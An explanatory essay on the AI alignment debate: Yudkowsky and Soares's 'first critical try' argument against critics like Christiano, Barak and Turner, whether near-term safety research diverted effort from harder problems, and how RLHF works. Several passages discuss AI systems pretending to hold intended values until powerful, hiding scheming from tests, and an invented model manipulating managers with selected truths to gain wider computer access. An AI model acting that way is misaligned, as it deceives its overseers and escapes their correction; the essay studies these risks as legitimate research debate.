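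*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* develops the idea with dogs. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to improve its score. Humans chose the settings in which dogs had to succeed, as developers choose training data and rewards, and many breeds now hardly ever attack people unprompted. But the essay doesn't treat dogs as proof of safety, because a superintelligent dog might replace humans with better owners, who would love it and play with it more than any human could.

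Another critic, Quintin Pope, took up Yudkowsky's example of ice cream, which people crave although it does little for their fitness. According to a summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so evolution had no chance to penalise the craving. Developers can penalise an AI that misbehaves, but only if they see the misbehaviour, and Yudkowsky worries about behaviour that nobody sees until the AI is already too powerful.

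Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a more basic objection. He pointed out that evolution is not the only process known to have produced human values. The brain's reward system also shapes each person's values, through many small changes over a lifetime. This process is more like AI training than natural selection is, and it has happened billions of times. Turner thinks people often end up valuing things other than what their reward system rewards, so his comparison does not show that an AI will adopt the goal its trainers intended. But it gives researchers a better example than evolution for studying how rewards turn into values.

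Turner also denied that alignment is especially likely to fail as an AI becomes more capable. He imagined a developer who wants an AI to value bananas. The AI values fruit in general and only pretends to prefer bananas. Once it is powerful, it kills everyone and produces all kinds of fruit. Training had given it the wrong goal, and gaining power didn't change that goal. An AI that truly valued bananas halfway through training would have a reason to protect that goal as it grew more capable, because losing it would mean fewer bananas.

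Turner said this was not a conclusive argument for safety, and he still expected instilling the right values to be hard. But if he is right, the decisive mistake happens while the system is still weak, so it is sensible to look for it in weak systems, provided researchers can tell a system that values bananas from one that is only pretending to.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent and natural selection are very different, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that the differences make matters worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes and has to produce an entire brain, so it had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship. The simplest way to make our ancestors look like good friends was to make them care about their friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers directly, so an AI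 can store a huge range of conversational patterns and talk like a friend without feeling friendship, just as it can predict what drunk people say without being drunk.

This argument doesn't need the condom example, which in one way weakens it, because the more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the less anyone can infer about AI from what happened to humans. Without the example, the argument is that training rewards behaviour and that several different goals can produce the same behaviour. Christiano largely accepts this. He agreed that a system learns how the world works more reliably than it learns to be nice, and that at some level of ability a very wide range of motives would lead to good behaviour in training. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether people will have chances to notice and correct the wrong motives.

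### The first critical try

*AGI Ruin* states in item 3 that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Christiano argued that researchers could still learn from earlier experiments, because they already had small models of alignment failures, interpretability standards they could not yet meet, and open theoretical questions, all of which would let them find out what works.

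Yudkowsky grants in item 3 that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so he does not quite make the claim that Christiano rejected. But in item 12 he describes the move from lower to higher intelligence as a drastic change of conditions, in which problems may return after a first patch has suppressed them. He and Christiano disagree about how much of the information from weaker systems will still apply after that change.

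Christiano saw no foreseeable way of building AI that would require developers to align a weak system and then hope that the result held in a vastly stronger one, because they keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He also expected training to weed out systems that hid their abilities, since developers select for impressive work. And he thought AI would greatly speed up alignment research before AI became catastrophically dangerous. He still thought AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

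Rohin Shah drew a similar contrast in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, an exchange from late 2021. He expected AI systems to begin with shallow rules of thumb that would gradually develop into the far-sighted planning Yudkowsky feared. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from one to the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. The book divides AI development into Before, when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and After, when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed.

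The online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* gives an example. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him pretend dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching, and they could still beat him up and refuse him the real job. He has never had the option of ordering an army to intimidate parliament. Researchers could likewise try to convince an AI in a laboratory that it could take over, then watch what it does. They would need a theory of how its mind works to know whether a real opportunity would affect it the same way, and they could not fully test that theory in advance.

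Barak thought this left out the steps between the town and the country. In practice there would be a series of Bobs. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and others would run a real town and then a province. The book's story requires each Bob to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, and to care so much about an eventual takeover by its successors that it passes up smaller chances to pursue its own goals. Barak found this very unlikely and expected increasingly large failures well before one that killed everyone.

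Yudkowsky replied that steady progress does not remove the gap between failures people can learn from and a failure that kills the people who would have learned from it. However small the steps, methods people develop while failures are survivable must still work when a failure could be lethal. Another participant agreed that the two situations differ but said the difference might not matter much, offering the analogy that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

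In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book, Clara Collier argued that people are limited to a single chance only if AI jumps rapidly from subhuman to superhuman ability. If progress is continuous, they get more than one. She complained that the book hardly defended the idea of a jump, though Yudkowsky had told her that his arguments don't depend on one. He is right in the narrow sense that even with gradual progress, there is a first time that an AI could succeed in taking over. But continuity still matters a great deal, because it lets researchers test their methods on systems much closer to that point than they could if there were a jump.

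Another reply to Barak described how gradual progress could still leave a large gap in the evidence. AI systems above some level of ability might reliably hide their plans, while none could take over until a much higher level. Between those levels, researchers would have few confirmed examples of scheming. They could learn from the clumsy schemers below the first level, but those might differ in important ways from the ones that never get caught. The person who raised this case called it fairly pessimistic but not totally implausible, and broadly agreed with Barak that people will probably be able to study scheming in advance.

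Barak does not, however, expect today's alignment methods to work on much stronger systems, and he thinks people could have many chances and miss them all. In an earlier essay, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he also concluded that the similarity between present and future systems makes research on current models more useful. The same similarity made him doubt any safety approach that shows no sign of working on current models, which would count against the purely theoretical research that MIRI favoured.

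A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged the book's thesis unproven. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares had left three questions open, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about this period.

### A model trained not to manipulate people

An invented case shows what each view has to assume. A company trains a weak model to advise its managers. The model sometimes invents a deadline or flatters a manager to get a request approved. Human raters rate these replies poorly, and after enough training the model stops. It might have learned any of three things.

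| What the model learned | Weak model, under test | Far more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| To leave people free to make up their own minds | Does not manipulate | Does not manipulate, even by new methods |
| To avoid the tactics that raters marked down | Does not manipulate | Uses tactics that no rater has seen |
| To avoid getting caught | Does not manipulate when raters might notice | Manipulates when it expects nobody to notice |

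The tests on the weak model can't distinguish between these. The company then makes the model far more capable. The model can now predict which true facts, in which order, will get a particular manager to approve almost anything, including wider access to the company's computers, so it no longer needs to invent a deadline.

On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the model became good at predicting managers because training corrected its wrong predictions about people. Training did not extend its rule against manipulation to cover carefully chosen truths, because the raters had never seen anyone manipulate a manager that way. On their view, if wider access would serve any goal the model has, it will use such truths to get that access.

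Christiano and Barak would expect the new skill to arrive in stages. An early version might leave out an obvious risk, and a manager would notice. The raters would then add such cases to the training, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and repeat this at each later stage. By the time the model could manipulate a government, it would have been through many rounds of correction. Turner would add that if the weak model really valued people's freedom to decide, it would have its own reason to keep that value as it grew more capable.

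Yudkowsky and Soares must assume that training usually teaches a model something narrower than its developers intended, or teaches it to avoid detection, and that later training fails to fix this in time. Later training could fail because the model's ability jumps suddenly, but also because the model hides its intentions well enough, so their argument can hold even if progress is gradual.

Christiano and Barak must assume that intermediate models make visible mistakes while the damage is still limited, that raters keep recognising manipulation as it becomes subtler, and that developers fix its cause instead of penalising the examples they catch. The covert behaviour that Barak's team found supports the first assumption. But one of his co-authors on that research warned that, as models get better at recognising tests and receive more safety training, the rate of observed misbehaviour will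 by default fall to zero and look like progress. The company in the example would see the same fall whether its model had learned to respect the managers' judgement or to avoid getting caught.

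## Whether near-term research drew people away from harder problems

Even if the lethal problem needs separate work, near-term research diverted effort from it only if the same researchers could have helped with it instead. People in the field have argued at length about why researchers choose near-term problems, but hardly anyone has measured what those researchers would otherwise have done.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

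*The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay by John Wentworth, gives the fullest account of how easy problems crowd out hard ones. It opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth calls research of this kind "streetlighting". He assumes that most of the field does this, and refers readers who disagree to his earlier posts and to Soares's review of other people's plans. He also apologises to the researchers whose thinking he guesses at.

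Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. In his example, two new graduates, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the evidence that people can see is misleading. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI policy. Bob has some small results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has produced something, but measuring how much his work helps humanity survive is very hard. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems. Wentworth points out that the easy problems might still be the right ones, since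 this selection effect would occur either way.

A second explanation concerns individuals. Carol is also interested in latent knowledge. She notices that an AI which tampers with its sensors could make some failures undetectable, and that this would ruin the usual cycle of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. She briefly wonders whether one could do without accurate sensors altogether, but within seconds she finds that she has no idea where to start and turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this "flinching away". Afterwards, Carol may justify her choice by saying that the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that an easier version will still help a little, or that she is only trying to make near-term AI safe enough to solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her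 treat her work as useful.

In Wentworth's account, AI companies contribute to the selection. He imagines a chief executive called Sam, who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy, either for political cover or because he is sincerely worried. Sam consults Eliezer, whose views imply that nobody can race safely, and Paul, whose views a determined enough person could read as permission to race. Sam adopts Paul's views, but the version that spreads through his company is more favorable to racing than what Paul believes. The names plainly refer to OpenAI's Sam Altman, Yudkowsky and Christiano, but Wentworth presents the story as a hypothetical and offers no evidence from inside a company. A reviewer who disliked almost everything else in the essay agreed that people at AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy.

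Both stories make it plausible that the field rewards tractable work, and Christiano had already agreed that people drift towards it. But they have different implications for what would have happened without near-term research. Alice leaves her problem because she is stuck, not because Bob's looks more attractive, and she would be just as stuck if nobody had ever funded research on debate. Carol better fits the charge that near-term research drew people away, since she needs an easier problem to turn to and friends who approve of it. If most of the people who gave up on the hard problem were like Alice, near-term research did very little harm to work on it.

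Wentworth's remedy supports this reading. He proposes recruiting new people rather than moving Bob to Alice's problem. He thinks the field recruits mainly through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that typical science undergraduates from typical universities can't find a way into the core problems. He would instead recruit people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience can see where to start, and have them form a community mostly separate from the present field. On this account, the hard problem lacked people able to work on it, and most near-term researchers could not have done that work.

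The reviewer who disliked the essay said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of participants in MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 10% of that cohort had a PhD, another 17% had a master's as their highest qualification, and 48% were still studying for a degree. The cohort was more qualified than a club of undergraduates, but degrees are a poor guide to who could make progress on the core problems.

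### Is it a mistake to prefer tractable work?

The same reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a full solution to the hard problem is worth 100 units and one more researcher raises the chance of finding it by one percentage point. That researcher adds 1 unit on average. If an easier problem is worth only 5 units but the researcher has a 40% chance of solving it, working on it adds 2 units on average, twice as much.

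Wentworth would reject the figure of 5. If solving the easier problem does nothing to prevent extinction, its value for this purpose is zero, however likely success is. The defence from tractability therefore works only if near-term research helps at least somewhat to prevent extinction, which the critics deny. The defence does show that a preference for tractable work isn't by itself evidence of a mistake, since sensible researchers who thought near-term work helped a little would make much the same choices as researchers who were avoiding the harder problem because it was daunting.

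Leo Gao, who works on language models and interpretability, made a different objection in the comments. He agreed that much prosaic alignment work is streetlighting, but said that most work in every field is bad, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference are useless for building AGI, yet AI has still advanced alarmingly fast. A few people do good work despite the incentives, so the bad work in a field doesn't show that the field lacks good work.

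Gao compared Wentworth to researchers who used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that made no progress towards real understanding of language. The networks did have many of the faults these critics named, but the critics were wrong to conclude that a method had made no progress towards intelligence because it hadn't yet produced all of it. Gao thought Wentworth was making the same mistake by comparing alignment research with a perfect version of itself.

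Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but he complained that in alignment the bad work also attracts the most attention and imitators. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and, when it came out, hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which described how language models improve with size. Wentworth then agreed that interpretability research was much healthier than the rest, and said it might plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. He thought four other lines of work that Gao defended, including model organisms, were basically useless for aligning an AI much more intelligent than people.

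This exchange weakens the essay's general argument. Wentworth exempts interpretability, but interpretability researchers face the same funders and the same pressure to publish, so the selection effect alone can't show that a line of research is worthless, and one has to judge each kind on its merits. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, the theoretical conference that Wentworth held up as a model, also objected to blanket dismissals. He believes that mathematical work on alignment is neglected and potentially crucial, and he feared that contempt for everything else would make it harder to win support for the mathematical work. Someone replying to him thought Wentworth had one valid worry, that it may become ever harder to attract talent and money to theory as experimental work comes to dominate the field.

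### How many people work on what

That worry is about how many people work on each kind of problem. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed public count. It lists organisations that do technical AI safety research, assigns each to one category, and estimates its number of full-time-equivalent researchers. For each estimate, McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. He estimates that 67 active organisations had 604 full-time-equivalent researchers in 2025. Adding up his rows by category gives the following totals.

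| Category | Full-time equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly experimental | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations of AI systems | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control (getting safe work from untrusted systems) | 11 |
| Systems of several AIs | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Other theory (the Alignment Research Center) | 4 |
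| Everything else | 26 |

Agent foundations thus makes up a little over 1% of the total. The categories are crude because each organisation gets only one. All 40 researchers listed for Anthropic count as interpretability, and all 30 at Google DeepMind count as mixed. Readers told McAleese that some figures looked too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The count also leaves out people at AI companies who work on safety only part of the time.

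*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), another survey, gives theory a somewhat larger share. Its compilers were not specialists and spent about two hours on each line of research. Their rough ranges for eight theoretical programmes add up to between 14 and 73 full-time equivalents, but some people appear under more than one heading and agent foundations itself has no estimate. They guessed 100 to 200 for the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, which is only one branch of interpretability. Theory is a small minority by either survey's count.

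Figures for earlier years are less reliable. McAleese had estimated about 300 technical researchers in 2022, so the total appears to have doubled in three years, though some of the increase comes from a longer list of organisations. For the years before that, his model gives every organisation its 2025 size from its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. The model's rows give 108 people in 2016, when his previous count had fewer than 50. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on extinction risk from AI that year. The model has about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

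With that warning, the same rows show 10 people working on agent foundations in 2016, all at MIRI, 18 in 2023 and 8 in 2025. Their share of the total fell from about 9% to about 1%, or from 20% or more if the lower total for 2016 is more accurate. But the number of people rose until 2024, then fell because MIRI closed its programme.

Theory's falling share of safety research is weak evidence that near-term work drew people away from it. The share would have fallen even if near-term research had brought in hundreds of newcomers and taken nobody from theory. Many of those newcomers might instead have become theorists if they hadn't found something easier to do, and the fall would look the same.

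Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have 90 of the 604 researchers, or about 15%. Even if the true number is twice as high, most technical safety researchers work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and smaller firms. If Sam's choice of strategy shaped the whole field, it must have done so mostly through prestige and the hope of a job, rather than by his employing researchers directly. The companies also have few safety staff compared with their other employees. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Building more capable AI competes for the same technical talent on a much larger scale than near-term safety research does.

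### Whether money was short

Near-term projects could also have harmed theory by taking its funding, but funding totals by research area are hard to compile. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) aimed to help funders see what others had already funded and how much, but reported that the amounts were hard to establish.

The evidence is better on whether funders had to choose between projects. In 2023 Wentworth wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had generally been able to fund every project they found promising and still had money left over, which they struggled to turn into new researchers. That situation had reversed within a month or two. A new grant round had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported Wentworth's own research, was reportedly short of money. He relied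 mostly on word of mouth.

If he was right, grants for near-term research before 2023 seldom left a promising theorist unfunded. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger made their criticisms during that period, in 2021 and 2022, and Wentworth's essay on the field came after it. Grantmakers could still have failed to see the promise in theorists' proposals and rejected them, but spending less on other people would not have fixed that. After the reversal, any grant to Bob could have left Alice unfunded.

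The growth of near-term research may even have made some donors more willing to fund theoretical work. One MIRI supporter argued that because MIRI's kind of work was becoming a much smaller share of safety research, an extra dollar for it was worth more than before. Nobody has counted how many donors thought this way, and many would be needed to offset a general drift towards work with visible results.

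### Would the newcomers have come anyway?

The most favourable reply is that near-term research recruited people who would never have worked on the lethal problem. A small experiment by Vael Gates and Collin Burns makes this plausible. They gave introductory readings on AI safety to 28 researchers, chosen at random from people who had published at major machine learning conferences in 2021. The researchers preferred technical pieces aimed at machine learning researchers to philosophical ones. Some disliked the emphasis on existential risk and asked for empirical evidence.

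That suggests a field offering only agent foundations would have drawn few machine learning researchers. But 28 people is a small sample, and someone who likes an article may not change careers because of it. A commenter on the results also pointed out that gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to topics that matter less for survival. Those newcomers would not help with the lethal problem, but they would not take anything away from work on it either.

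Career surveys offer more direct evidence. The MATS retrospective asked participants what they might have done that winter without the programme, and allowed more than one answer. It found that 24% might have done independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% might have done it with one, while 21% might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment and 13% might have taken classes. Between 24% and 37% therefore named independent alignment research, depending on how many gave both answers. MATS could have diverted some of this group from harder problems, but the group could equally consist of people who would have done near-term research alone and less well. The answers don't distinguish these cases.

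The organisers of a 2022 introductory course on AI alignment estimated how many people it had brought into the field. The number of participants working on AI safety more or less full-time rose from 18 when the course began to 123 later. Using the participants' earlier career plans and a 2024 survey, the organisers judged that 20 of the additional 105, about a fifth, would not have been in the field without the course. They thought they had only sped up or improved the work of the other 85.

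These surveys have serious weaknesses. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, which could mean anything from a slim chance to near-certainty. MATS (2026) warns that its data on alumni outcomes come mainly from engaged, successful people who chose to respond, and that their views of the programme's effect on them are subjective. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of such schemes, reports that Chris Clay gathered more than 600 profiles of former fellows from nine programmes and in January 2024 publicly asked for someone to find out what proportion would have entered AI safety anyway, but that nobody had done so as far as the auditor could tell.

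Even that study would not settle the dispute over dilution, because it would only show how many people a fellowship brought into the field. The dispute depends on how many of them would have worked on the lethal problem if near-term research had not existed, and nobody has asked them.

The loss of senior researchers to near-term work may also matter more than the loss of newcomers. By one estimate, research fellowships of this kind will produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and organisations report a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. If so, near-term research would have done more harm by occupying one person able to lead a theoretical programme than by attracting twenty beginners. Stuart Armstrong is the clearest example of an experienced theorist who moved to near-term work, but by his own account he moved because theory had stopped yielding results, so his case is like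 Alice's rather than Carol's.

### A sum with invented numbers

The effect depends on how many people near-term safety research drew away from the hard problem and how many it later led there, and nobody knows either number. Suppose 100 people enter near-term research, ten of whom would otherwise have worked on the hard problem. If five of the 100 later move to the hard problem because they have learned enough to see why it matters, the hard problem has a net loss of five people.

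The result changes sign as soon as the number who cross over exceeds the number diverted.

| Of 100 entrants | Would have taken up the hard problem | Cross over to it later | Effect on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 10 | 5 | 5 fewer people |
| Most come from outside the field | 3 | 5 | 2 more |
| Most were already committed to alignment | 25 | 5 | 20 fewer |
| Crossing over is common | 10 | 15 | 5 more |

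The 90 people in the first case who would never have taken up the hard problem don't count as a loss, even if their research is useless. Soares estimated how much work misses the lethal problem, but a critic can't use that amount to measure diversion because it includes work by people like them.

The result could change because many of the ten might have given up anyway, as Alice did. If eight would have, near-term research took only two lasting researchers from the hard problem. If the five who cross over give up at the same rate, only one of them lasts, and the hard problem is still one researcher short. If their experience helps three of them last, the hard problem gains one. But someone who crosses over after four years has missed four years of work on the hard problem, which is a heavy loss if the field has only ten researchers.

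The sum also assumes that near-term research contributes nothing to solving the lethal problem. In the first case, 95 people remain in near-term research. If each contributes a nineteenth as much as someone working on the lethal problem directly, they make up the whole shortfall of five. The critics' argument therefore works only if near-term research is almost completely useless for the lethal problem or diverted a large number of people from it.

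There is only anecdotal evidence of how many researchers cross over. One participant in the debate over Wentworth's essay said that experimental researchers are often willing to discuss how their work might fail, and even to change direction, when a critic engages with the details of their papers. He complained that people who worry about the core problems seldom engage with those details and mostly repeat their general objection. If he is right, the critics could have improved the balance themselves. Wentworth doubted it. He had just written a detailed critique of AI control research and expected it to lead almost nobody to do anything useful.

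### Mostly noise, or fifty people

Yudkowsky's own claims in *AGI Ruin* pose a difficulty for his version of the charge. He says that a billion dollars would buy the field mostly noise, that he doesn't know how to teach people to notice lethal difficulties unprompted, and that reading his list of these difficulties can't turn anybody into a core alignment researcher. In his view, a person who could do the work would have been able to write the list without prompting, and apparently nobody had.

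If almost nobody in the field could do the real work on alignment, as Yudkowsky believes, near-term research diverted hardly anyone who could. The researchers who trained image classifiers or language models would have produced more useless work had they turned to the lethal problem, so their absence didn't set back progress on it. Yudkowsky can't easily also claim that the field's choice of topics prevented much of the real work.

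He could respond in two ways. First, he could argue that the noise itself did the harm. Wentworth has argued something similar about other academic fields. A little bad research does no harm while competent people can still find one another, but a lot of it hides them from each other and from newcomers looking for someone to learn from. Near-term research could do damage this way without diverting a single researcher. But this argument requires that the few researchers working on the lethal problem were hard to find, which is doubtful, because a handful of well-known people did most of this work and published on the same forums.

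Another defence of the claim is that the few people who were diverted mattered enormously. Yudkowsky concedes in *AGI Ruin* that very talented people who are interested, well read and preferably still in their twenties are more likely than others to make core contributions. In the 2021 chat, he said that something might go right with another ten people like Christiano. On this view, losing ten such people could be decisive. But Christiano worked on near-term problems at OpenAI before founding a theoretical group, so his career gives little reason to think that starting with near-term work keeps people from harder problems.

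Soares avoids the difficulty, because his wish for fifty theorists instead of three to six assumes that more people would help. He also wrote that he would start to think the odds were good if two hundred people were pursuing about a hundred fairly independent approaches as promising as Wentworth's theoretical work, even though he expected any given approach to fail. On this view, independent attempts are valuable even when each is unlikely to succeed. If each had a 2% chance, fifty attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, and five would have about a 10% chance.

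The increase Soares wanted was also small compared with the field. Going from six researchers to fifty would have taken 44 people, about 15% of the roughly 300 McAleese counted in 2022. So on Soares's view, near-term research could have done serious harm by diverting one researcher in seven. The argument is weakest in assuming that those 44 people existed. Soares had said that MIRI funded or had offered to fund almost everyone he knew of with a suitable idea, and fifty people pursuing versions of the same idea would not be making fifty independent attempts.

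### MIRI after 2017

MIRI is a useful comparison because it had few of the incentives that the critics blame. Its researchers and donors believed that misaligned AI could be lethal, and it didn't depend on academic journals. If near-term work and the pressure to publish were the main obstacles, MIRI should have made much better progress than the rest of the field.

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a new programme of research, separate from the agent foundations work it had already published. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep its research results private by default, which removed almost all pressure to publish. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the new programme had made limited progress and that its research leaders were looking for more promising approaches.

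In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its older theoretical team also left that year. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) says that donations used to lead to publications on alignment, and have more recently led to work on technical governance and to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. By McAleese's count, the theoretical team's closure removed ten people from agent foundations, more than were still working in it a year later, although some may have continued independently.

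This record is evidence against the idea that people would have solved the lethal problem if they had been left alone to work on it. MIRI's researchers had chosen the hard problem and had every encouragement to stay with it, and they ended up where Alice did, including the move to policy. But MIRI is a single organisation with a small staff who shared many assumptions, and Soares had asked for fifty people with different ideas. Its failure makes it less likely that an extra researcher would have succeeded, but we can't infer from it what a much larger and more varied group would have done.

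MIRI's reason for stopping also affects when diversion could have mattered. If theory needs decades and the field no longer has them, then by MIRI's own reckoning, a researcher who chose language models over agent foundations in 2024 hardly set back work on the lethal problem. Such choices would have done more harm in the late 2010s, when the whole field had perhaps a hundred people, promising projects were seldom short of money, and MIRI was hiring.

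## Training on human feedback as a reply

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It grew out of near-term safety research and helped turn language models into chatbots. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, defends it as a necessary first step towards aligning much more capable systems. If he is right, the dilution charge is wrong in its second premise, that near-term research does not address the lethal problem.

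### How RLHF works

RLHF is meant for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. It has three steps, which developers repeat in order or run at the same time.

1. People compare outputs. The AI produces two answers to a question, or two short clips of a robot moving, and a person picks the better one.
2. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every output a score, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the comparisons.
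3. Reinforcement learning trains the AI itself, known as the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the person, who could never judge every attempt.

Suppose the reward model gives output A the score *r*(A) and output B the score *r*(B). The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))),

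where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training penalises the reward model by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so if people kept picking B, training would raise B's score and lower A's.

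The 2017 version also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. That lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however far apart the scores are. The assumption accounts for careless slips, but not for mistakes that most raters make in the same direction.

### From backflips to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, cited Bostrom's book and *Concrete Problems* to explain why it matters if a machine's objective differs from what people want. Their AI never saw the true score for a task and learned only from people who compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior, usually spending three to five seconds on each pair.

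| Task | Human comparisons per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Clear learning on most, but it never beat the first level of *Qbert* |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
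| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game *Enduro* | About 1,300 | Stayed level much of the time, though changes of scenery confused it |

The backflip shows why the method was attractive. A person can recognize a good backflip at a glance, but it is hard to define one in terms of joint angles and speeds. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, and that it produced a less elegant backflip than under an hour of human feedback did.

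The experiments also had instructive failures. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an AI playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. People had to keep giving feedback as the AI's behaviour changed. In another case, a robot hand meant to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

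Christiano planned to move quickly to language models. A prototype in mid-2017 disappointed him, and he later said his timetable had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, a colleague at OpenAI, built a larger team that finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Christiano returned to theory at the start of 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used RLHF in training their chatbots (Casper, Davies et al., 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

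### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF and still thought it had been worthwhile. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge how much they would like the consequences of its actions, and to train it on those judgments. He expected simple versions to run into trouble and possibly fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

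Before 2017, most researchers Christiano spoke to had a more mundane objection, that human judgement was too expensive to use for training an AI, so they took little interest in the deeper difficulties. He wanted to remove this objection so that people would start working on those difficulties.

He mainly argued that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that it is hard to persuade anyone to work on a speculative problem that RLHF would leave unsolved when nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem. He also thought that much of the older alignment research addressed difficulties that RLHF removes and missed the important ways RLHF fails.

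Like RLHF, later proposals such as debate and recursive reward modelling require a system to learn a reward from judgements that are expensive to collect. Debate is the method that Bob studied in Wentworth's example. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. Christiano considered both plausible ways of aligning mildly superhuman AI.

He thought a working system would also teach researchers things that argument could not, including how it really fails and how to put a theoretical idea into practice. He complained that Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, when some were little more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants for the raters.

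In defending RLHF research, Christiano conceded part of the complaint about the word "alignment". He wrote that improving RLHF does not automatically count as alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He was most interested in cases where a model appears to know what people want but does something else.

He also conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but was off by a factor of about 100 in model size. Most of the follow-up work became practical only with models larger than GPT-3. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on ideas that suited small models. Christiano found this the most compelling argument that his early work had made little difference. It weakens his claim about first steps, because a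 first step is less valuable if the follow-up work is impractical for several years.

### Did it speed up AI?

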